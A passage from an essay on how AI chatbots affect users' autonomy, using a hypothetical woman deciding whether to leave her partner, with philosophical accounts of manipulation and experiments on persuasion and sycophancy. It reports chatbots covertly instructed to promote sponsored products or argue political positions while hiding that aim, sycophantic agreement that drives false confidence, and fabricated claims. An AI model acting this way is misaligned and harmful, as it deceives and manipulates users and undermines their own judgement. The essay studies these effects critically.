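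There is better evidence that people hold some of these beliefs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite research in which many users attributed some degree of conscious experience to language models, and frequent users did so more. They add that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Marketing may also contribute, since Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, found that how others present these systems affects what people think the systems can do.

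People also overestimate how impartial chatbots are. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, users typically underestimate how far a chatbot's answers lean in their favour. A shopping experiment found that most people also missed a chatbot's commercial bias. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. When participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did. Participants in the chatbot group knew they were using a chatbot, but only about 22% of them reported noticing any bias.

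These beliefs would affect Ana's decision in different ways. If an old friend said "I'm worried about you", that would be some evidence against her partner, because the friend has seen them together and doesn't worry about everyone. A chatbot that said the same thing would have no such history. But it could still be right about Ana's partner without caring about her, as a surgeon can be right about an operation without caring about the patient. So a false belief that the chatbot cares may mostly affect how much she tells it and how often she comes back to it.

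How far she should trust the chatbot's verdict depends on whether it is impartial. If she had known that its answers tend to favour the user, she might have given less weight to its claim about silent men, and stayed. Her mistake in thinking it impartial would then be material to her decision, even if it were her only one.

### Beliefs that may be true, or only pretended

Marchegiani's argument requires the user's belief to be false, and people disagree about whether some of these beliefs are false. If caring involves feelings, most experts who have given an opinion think that chatbots don't care. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems at the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system with subjective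 experience existed in 2024, but 25% that one would by 2034. Both surveys predate today's systems, and there is still no agreed theory of consciousness.

Understanding is more open to dispute. Some cognitive scientists say that language models know nothing in the human sense. But Freire and colleagues also describe a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can ascribe some mental states to chatbots without assuming they are equivalent to ours. This is easier for beliefs and desires, which we can understand in an undemanding sense, than for conscious experience.

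So Ana might be right that the chatbot understood her question. But it had only her side of the story, so she would still be wrong to think that it understood her relationship. We don't need a theory of mind to see that, or to find out whether a shopping assistant has instructions to sell certain books.

Some users may not hold the false belief at all. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the fiction. If Ana reads "I'm worried about you" in this spirit, she has no false belief about being cared for, and Marchegiani's argument doesn't apply. Mallory thinks people can still learn about the world this way, much as they do from scientific instruments. But pretence can turn into belief, and Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself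 to feel liked by a chatbot?*, discusses the self-deception that can enter into emotional relationships with AI. People who weep for a character on stage don't usually make major decisions on the character's advice, so a user who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice may no longer be pretending.

### What disclosure changes

If people's choices depend on a false belief, correcting the belief should change some of those choices. As evidence, Marchegiani cites a 2019 sales experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. The chatbot sold as much as experienced human workers when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When they knew, sales were about 80% lower and conversations were shorter. Marchegiani infers that customers in the first group were applying human norms to a machine. They may have been, but sales could also have fallen because customers who ended conversations early heard less of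 the sales pitch, and because customers in 2019 had good reason to doubt that a chatbot would be much use.

More recent experiments have mostly found that labels make little difference to persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it. The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The increase was only about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance.

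Earlier studies had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message poorly predict whether it changes their minds.

The experiment's null result is evidence against the idea that people were persuaded because they believed the author was human, since many participants did believe this and it made little difference. The result doesn't rule out a small effect. Among participants who believed their labels, the gap was nearly two points and close to statistical significance, and older people reacted more strongly against the AI label. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of believing the author was an expert, because both labels mentioned an expert.

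Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before that rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults, each of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. This null result is weak evidence about the effect of correcting a false belief, because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew that they had talked to an AI.

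A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. This group shifted by only 6.3 points. A good part of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing its purpose, although the experiment can't separate the effect of learning that it aimed to persuade from the effect of learning that it was hiding this aim. The smaller shift also doesn't prove that people judged better, because some may have discounted sound evidence along with the spin.

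Disclosing a purpose doesn't always work this well. Salvi and colleagues warned one group of shoppers that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and marked those books "Sponsored". The share who chose one fell only from 61% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps many of them didn't mind, since a sponsored book can still be good, or they didn't take in the warning. When the researchers later explained the steering to everyone and identified the sponsored books, the share of shoppers who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had already been warned.

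None of this refutes Marchegiani's claims about choices other than whether to accept an argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so they couldn't measure whether a label makes people end the conversation, which may be part of what happened in 2019. A user who wanted a human listener also doesn't have one, even if a label would have changed her views on policy very little.

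Ana already knew she was talking to an AI, so a label would have given her no new information. A reminder that the chatbot had only her side of the quarrel would have been more useful. These experiments didn't test such a reminder, but Ana could have described the quarrel again as her partner would and checked whether the chatbot gave the same verdict.

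## Persuasion, manipulation and whether intention matters

Ana can know she is talking to a chatbot and still come away with a different view of her partner, which may be a good thing. If the chatbot tells her something true that bears on her decision, she can better run her own life. Other kinds of influence take some of that control away from her. Philosophers disagree about whether an influence does this solely because of what happens in her mind, or whether it also matters that somebody intended it.

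### Ways of moving someone

Pugh classifies influences by where they act on a person's decision. Rational persuasion works through reasons. In factual persuasion, the persuader points out a fact about the options, such as a large hole in the bridge a friend is about to cross. This assumes the friend doesn't want to fall in. If two people agree on the facts but want different things, the persuader has to talk about values instead, which Pugh calls evaluative persuasion. For example, she might ask a smoker whether he enjoys his cigarettes or only reaches for them out of habit.

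A chatbot could persuade Ana of a fact by telling her that many people go quiet because they feel overwhelmed. It could use evaluative persuasion by asking her whether she could live with the silences even if her partner meant no harm by them. Neither interferes with how she gets from information to action, because she uses her own judgment in arriving at what she wants.

Many medical ethicists distrust evaluative persuasion, and Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors they may recommend an option but must not pressure the patient to accept it. Pugh thinks doctors can go further. If a patient refuses a life-saving injection because the needle will hurt a little, her doctor can argue with her about whether that is a good enough reason, although there is a danger that she will give in without being convinced.

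Deception disturbs the chain at the point where Ana forms her beliefs. Pugh uses the word broadly, for any influence that gives a person a false belief or leaves her without a true one she needs for her decision. In his example, a doctor tells Maurice, who has motor neurone disease, that he will get weaker but that they will make him "as comfortable as possible". The doctor never names the disease, and Maurice concludes that it isn't very serious. A chatbot would deceive Ana in this sense if it falsely told her that silences of more than two days are a clinical sign of abuse. She might still reason well, since it often makes sense to believe what one is told.

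Informational manipulation can use true information, but it presents that information in a way that makes people reason badly about it. Patients with lung cancer find surgery more attractive when a doctor gives the figures as chances of living rather than as chances of dying. A patient who would choose surgery under one description and radiotherapy under the other is inconsistent. Similarly, a chatbot could tell Ana that her partner shut her out on four days last month, or that he was warm and talkative on all but four. If she would leave after one sentence and stay after the other, the problem is how she reasons from the information to a judgment.

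Psychological manipulation acts directly on what a person wants, bypassing her beliefs. A doctor might tell a reluctant patient that he is just being awkward, and that her other patients do as they are told. This gives him no reason to think the treatment is any good. A chatbot would do the same to Ana if it responded to her hesitation with "strong women don't stay". She might want to leave more than before, without having learned anything about her partner.

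Emotion alone doesn't make an influence manipulative. Pugh uses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a woman who returns money she has embezzled after her father tells her that he didn't raise her to be a thief. He shames her, but the shame lets her see reasons she already had to return it. A harder case comes from a study in which elderly people read a description of advanced dementia and some also watched a two-minute film about it. Of those who saw the film, 86% said they would want only comfort care in that condition, compared with 64% of the rest. Two bioethicists treated the film's effect as influence through emotion. Pugh replies that the film may simply have made the facts more vivid, in which case it helped people decide rationally.

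Even a desire produced by manipulation can later become a person's own. If subliminal advertising makes someone want to donate to charity, he may find out, think it over and decide he is glad to donate. But people seldom think over an influence they never noticed, so the effects of hidden manipulation tend to last.

### Three doctors

Taylor, who defends the Revisionary View, thinks that a person loses autonomy when someone else controls her decision, but that a false belief doesn't reduce autonomy in itself. He uses three versions of one story to show what control requires. A man with high blood pressure will not take any drug that could harm his sex life. His doctor prescribes one that can, and the man takes it without hearing about the side effect.

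In one version, the doctor knows about the side effect and lies because she wants him to take the drug. In another, she sincerely believes there isn't one. In the last, she knows about it but doesn't care whether he takes the drug. She hands him a list that someone else compiled, which leaves the side effect out, and she is too lazy to correct it.

Taylor holds that only the lying doctor takes over her patient's decision, because she has decided what he will do and shaped his beliefs so that he will do it. The careless doctor has the same knowledge, but if the patient asked directly about his sex life, she would tell him the truth, while the liar would lie again. So for Taylor, one person usurps another's autonomy only if she intends to control the other's decision and succeeds.

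Pugh looks at it from the patient's side. All three men lack the same piece of information and swallow a pill they would have refused. Beauchamp and Childress make understanding a condition of autonomy, so Pugh finds it odd that they count only intentional deception as undermining autonomy. He argues similarly about psychological manipulation. Those who say that it must be intentional also accept that psychiatric illness can control a patient's decisions, even though an illness has no intentions.

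Pugh agrees, though, that intention adds something, and illustrates this with a ship. Its captain may fail to reach port because she is lost, because the wheel is spinning freely and the wind sets the course, or because a usurper has taken the helm. The ship ends up in the wrong place in every case, but only the usurper has replaced the captain's will with his own. Pugh calls this heteronomy and distinguishes it from mere non-autonomy, in which nobody is steering. He adds that the usurper has to succeed, so a lie that the patient sees through doesn't dominate him in any significant sense.

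This fits with most of what is attractive in Taylor's view. The patient whose doctor lied has a special grievance, because she effectively took the final say away from him while he still appeared to have it. In the terms used earlier, she damaged his sovereignty. The other two doctors didn't, but all three damaged their patients' non-alienation by leading them to act against something the patients cared about.

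Pugh's broad use of "deception" is less attractive, because most people would say that the sincere doctor misinformed her patient rather than deceived him. But one can reserve the word for liars and still accept his point about autonomy.

It also matters how much checking we can expect from the person who was misled. Pugh thinks that adults have some responsibility to find things out for themselves, but that patients hand much of that responsibility to their doctors, who know much more. Ana may feel that she can do the same with a chatbot. It probably has more information than she does about relationships in general, but she knows far more about this one.

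### Whose purpose a chatbot serves

In the first case, a chatbot with no stake in what Ana does tells her, falsely, that silence after a quarrel is a tactic of control. For Taylor, this is like the sincere doctor's mistake or a misprinted leaflet, and Ana directs herself when she leaves. For Pugh, she lacks a true belief that she needed, so her autonomy suffers although nobody has usurped it.

Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can intend anything, but Taylor's direct question can be applied without settling that. Ana could ask the chatbot whether the silences might have an innocent explanation. If it gives her a fair one, it resembles the careless doctor. If it finds a way to discredit every innocent explanation she suggests, something is steering her towards leaving, and whether we call that an intention matters less.

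Now suppose that a dating company runs the chatbot and has secretly instructed it to encourage separations, because single people buy subscriptions. The company has never heard of Ana, but that hardly excuses it, since a fraudster who emails a million strangers still means to control whoever replies. If the chatbot moves her with false or slanted claims, Taylor and Pugh can agree that the company has taken control of her.

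Someone can intend a chatbot to persuade people without intending it to manipulate them. A health charity, for example, could instruct a chatbot to argue openly, and with good evidence, that people should stop smoking. The charity would be trying to change what people decide by giving them reasons.

Owners can also change a chatbot's instructions at any time. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Republican political philosophers, who understand freedom as not being at another's mercy, hold that the mere capacity to interfere at will is domination. On that view, the owner of any chatbot dominates its users even if the owner never alters its answers. Pugh uses a narrower idea, which requires actual interference.

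A chatbot trained on users' approval is the most awkward of these cases. It may offer Ana an innocent explanation if she seems to hope for one, and a damning one if she seems to hope for that. Its only fixed aim, if it has one, is her approval, so it isn't steering her towards either decision. On Taylor's account, then, nobody has taken over her decision to leave. A company that knows about this tendency and releases the chatbot anyway most resembles the careless doctor. If the company designed the chatbot to keep her coming back, she may have a complaint in Taylor's terms about the hours she spends talking to it, but still not about leaving her partner.

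On Pugh's account, she can complain about both. Her belief may be as unfounded as if someone had lied to her, and it does the same damage to her decision. That seems right, because what she lost doesn't depend on what people at the company intended. Their intentions matter more for deciding whom to blame.

The dispute affects what researchers look for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Read strictly, this definition excludes the approval-trained chatbot because nobody set out to get around Ana's reasoning, though a test based on effects would include it.

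### Framing as a nudge

Enoch discusses manipulation by looking at nudges, which are changes to the setting of a choice that predictably affect what people choose, without removing options or making them significantly harder or more expensive to choose. One of his examples is placing bacon below eye level. In another, a man who wants his partner to agree to his choice of holiday waits until after dinner to raise it, because he knows she is more accommodating after a good meal. He hasn't lied to her or threatened her. But if nearly all their decisions were made this way, they would not be treating each other as autonomous people.

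He argues that a nudge breaks the link between a person's say and her commitments. She may still live by them, but no longer because the choice was hers. This can happen even if the nudge improves her thinking, for example, if the partner is stubborn before dinner and more reasonable after it.

Giving someone information doesn't have to break this link. If you tell Enoch that a dish contains bacon and he leaves it, your remark helps to explain his choice, but it works through his reasoning, and your phrasing makes no difference. Enoch contrasts this with an employer who gives her staff good reasons to save more for retirement, but does so in a deep voice because she knows people trust deep voices. She partly persuades them and partly nudges them, and their choice is autonomous to a degree.

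A chatbot's wording can work like the deep voice. When Ana tells it that her partner didn't speak for four days, it could describe this as "punishing you" or as "needing time to cool off". If she would have left after either description, the wording explains very little. If she leaves only because of the harsher one, a good explanation of why she left has to mention it, and the link is at least partly cut.

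However, "punishing you" both frames the partner's behaviour and makes a true or false claim about his motive. Some apparent framing in a chatbot's answer is likewise an unsupported factual claim, which Ana could challenge if she noticed it. Enoch's diagnosis also applies most directly when Ana makes a choice that fits her commitments. If her partner is caring and the wording leads her to leave him, her choice doesn't fit her commitments, and that is a greater loss than not getting credit for one that does.

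Enoch's view on intention falls between Taylor's and Pugh's. If the cafeteria owner puts the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason, the placement affects customers as much as if it were deliberate. But we would usually not mention the shelf when explaining what they chose, so he thinks they lose less autonomy or none. He does allow for structural nudges, which are part of a social arrangement rather than anyone's plan. A chatbot whose training tilts thousands of conversations about relationships the same way is a good candidate. An explanation of why one woman left her partner might not mention the tilt, but an explanation of a rise in separations among the chatbot's users would have to.

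In his view, whether nudging is wrong depends on what the people involved owe one another. It's fine for a man to smile when he brings up the holiday, but he shouldn't bypass his partner's reasoning altogether. An adviser people consult about their marriages presumably owes them more than a cafeteria owes its customers.

### Objective or effect

The EU's AI Act reflects both sides of the dispute about intention. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

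The word "objective" fits Taylor's lying doctor, while "effect" covers the kind of unintended influence that concerns Pugh. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" makes intention relevant again, and a company whose chatbot had learned to flatter could argue that nobody chose flattery as a technique. Ana would also have to show significant harm, which the preamble ties mainly to health and financial interests, and losing a caring partner may not count. Legislators have practical reasons to look at effects, since outsiders can measure them more easily than they can prove a company's intent.

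AI developers have published their own rules on persuasion. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to Pugh's line between persuasion and manipulation, and like Pugh, it allows some appeals to emotion.

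Anthropic also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about. This test would identify the problem with the dating company's chatbot. It works less well for a chatbot that says "punishing you" out of a habit from training, because there may be no hidden purpose to disclose. OpenAI's ban on agendas has the same limitation, which may be why the company has a separate rule against sycophancy.

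### How strongly chatbots persuade

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots concern politics. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. The conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In one of the study's experiments, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

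Giving the model information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive on average, though many people had feared that chatbots would tailor their arguments to each person's weak spots. The most persuasive strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies borrowed from psychology, such as recasting an argument in the other person's moral terms, were less persuasive than that instruction.

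Many of the facts in this seemingly rational persuasion were wrong. Across the whole study, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. Across two open models, one small and one large, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

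The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it persuaded people no better. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Taylor's lying doctor intends both to persuade and to deceive. The researchers also intended the chatbots to persuade, but outside that test they asked for high-quality facts, not falsehoods. Pugh would still be concerned about a participant who changed her mind about a tax because of an invented figure.

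In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled people in four experiments. The 6,923 participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation on average, and could win up to £1,000.

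| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Any benefit was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. But when they made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

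The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

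In all these experiments, people were paid to sit down and discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot can do when people haven't been asked to discuss it. They built an assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks, with a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

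Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have changed it by one point, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but this raised the figure to only 60%. Even if the whole effect came from those users, the average effect on them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations.

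The campaign was weak for some reason other than its hidden purpose. During the first month, Velez and colleagues also paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly told it to take a favourable view of social media with some users and a balanced view with the rest. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work quite well once people are talking about the subject.

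### Why a large effect is not the same as lost autonomy

These numbers measure how far people's opinions moved, not how much autonomy they lost, which depends on how the change came about. Someone who had never thought about basic income might reasonably change her mind a great deal after hearing a good argument. The film about dementia produced a 22-point gap between the two groups, but it may have helped its viewers decide well.

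Influence can also be wrong when its effect is small. The voters who used the covert assistant barely changed their views on average, but the researchers had tried to change those views without the voters' knowledge. Taylor could say that the attempt at control mostly failed. But it succeeded with any voters it won over, and the average doesn't show how many there were.

The comparison with people also makes the size of an effect hard to interpret. Debaters persuaded people in much the same way as the AI, by making more claims. If moving someone by 13 points takes away her autonomy, a debating champion who moves her by 8 should take away a good part of it too. Few people think debating does this, so anyone worried about the AI has to point to something other than the size of the effect.

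The better evidence for worry is that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In rational persuasion, a person is supposed to accept a claim only if it survives her scrutiny, and here scrutiny doesn't seem to have filtered out much. Participants need not have been careless, since nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

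However, other evidence suggests that the AI did not simply overwhelm participants. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the human persuaders' effect did. In a more direct test by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot lost about half its influence when people could read its instructions, so at least that half depended on something they might not have accepted had they known about it.

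None of these experiments involved a decision like Ana's, because participants discussed policies that somebody else had picked and could lose at most a pound. In one way, Ana is more exposed to influence than they were. The covert assistant failed mainly because its users seldom brought up basic income, whereas Ana brought up her partner and asked the chatbot what it thought of him.

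## When the chatbot agrees with what the user already thinks

Suppose Ana herself came up with the idea that her partner was manipulating her. She had wondered about it for weeks. One night she told the chatbot what she thought and asked if she was right. It said yes. After the next quarrel she asked again, it said yes again, and she left him.

This case is harder for theories of authenticity than any of the earlier ones. Ana supplied the belief, endorses it, and holds it firmly. Nobody wanted her to leave. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on research into human conversation to point out that even ordinary flattery usually serves the flatterer's interest. A chatbot trained on approval would probably have agreed just as readily if Ana had typed that she was overreacting, yet she came away far more confident than her evidence justified.

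### Good reasoning about a bad source

Ana starts with a probability of 0.2 that her partner is manipulative, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. She takes the chatbot for a decent but fallible judge. She assumes that it says yes 80% of the time when a partner is manipulative and 20% of the time when he isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of those figures:

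new odds = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = old odds × 4

The first yes raised her probability to 0.5, or even odds, and the second raised it to 0.8, or 4 to 1. Given what she stood to gain and lose, leaving made sense at any probability above one third, so the first yes was enough to justify it.

But if the chatbot says yes to 90% of people who phrase the question as she does, whatever their partners are like, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and her probability should stay at 0.2 however often she asks. Two yeses in a row about a caring man would then happen 81% of the time, rather than the 4% she assumed.

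Ana made no mistake in her reasoning, so telling her to think harder wouldn't help. Her mistake was about the source.

Real chatbots are probably somewhere in between. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. That is far above the 20% Ana assumed, though her question is slightly different and newer models have replaced most of those tested. If her chatbot said yes 75% of the time when it should and 50% of the time when it shouldn't, each yes would multiply her odds by 1.5. Her probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.27 after one yes and to 0.36 after two.

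Even that holds only if the second yes is new evidence. If she described her partner the same way both times, the second yes mostly repeats the first, and she shouldn't give it full weight.

### Models of how confidence spirals

A chatbot can also mislead Ana by its choice of examples, without giving a verdict. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider an ideal reasoner who tells a chatbot her hypothesis, gets back examples generated to fit it, and treats them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average probability many such users assign to each hypothesis doesn't change, so as a group they learn nothing. But each user who keeps getting such examples becomes increasingly certain of the hypothesis she happened to name.

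They tested this on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot showed them another set of numbers.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
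|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The researchers designed the confirming examples to obey the true rule, so people can become surer of a wrong idea without seeing anything false. The size of the fall in the random group is less certain, because 16% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guess. People may also give up a guess about numbers more easily than a suspicion about someone they live with.

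In a longer conversation, what Ana says next depends on what the chatbot said last. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built this feedback into a simulation. An ideal reasoner wants to know which of two claims is true, and begins at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
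2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. If it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the claim she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
4. She updates as if the report were impartial, which multiplies her odds by 1.5 one way or the other.

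Each report shifts her belief only slightly, but once one side has twelve more reports than the other, she is over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half the conversations when all of them were. When every reply is sycophantic, the replies don't depend on the truth, and the user ends up believing whichever side her first remark favored.

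Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never makes anything up but still picks the evidence that suits the user. This made spirals rarer, but sycophancy still increased them. The second was to make the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how often it is during the conversation. She spiralled much less, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial one. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious enough for her to discount it. When they combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than the one that made things up, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when everything the chatbot says is true.

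If an informed user reasons ideally and her expectations about the chatbot are right, she can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. That could still be a great many people, given how many use chatbots. But Ana is like the uninformed user, for whom there is no such limit.

Chandra and colleagues also say that an ideal reasoner sets an upper bound on how well real people could resist spiraling. I don't think this is quite right, because someone who ignored the chatbot completely would never spiral, though she wouldn't learn anything from it either.

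*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. The paper also objects that the existing models leave out every influence on the user except the chatbot. In another later model, from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. For Ana, that evidence might come from a friend who knows them both.

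### What happens to real users

People who talk to a sycophantic chatbot come away surer that they are in the right than people whose chatbot criticises them. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The gaps were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

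In one of these experiments, sycophantic advice had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the arithmetic, since the more Ana trusts the chatbot's agreement, the more it raises her confidence.

However, the other chatbot in these experiments disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than agreement raising it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain of their views after each session than users of the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them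 blame the other person more.

A smaller experiment also suggests that a chatbot's agreement may mainly keep users from losing confidence, as they might after a franker answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policies with a chatbot in one of four styles. The style did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how much their confidence changed on average. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a chatbot told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% of those with an ordinary one. Users also rated the more accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying.

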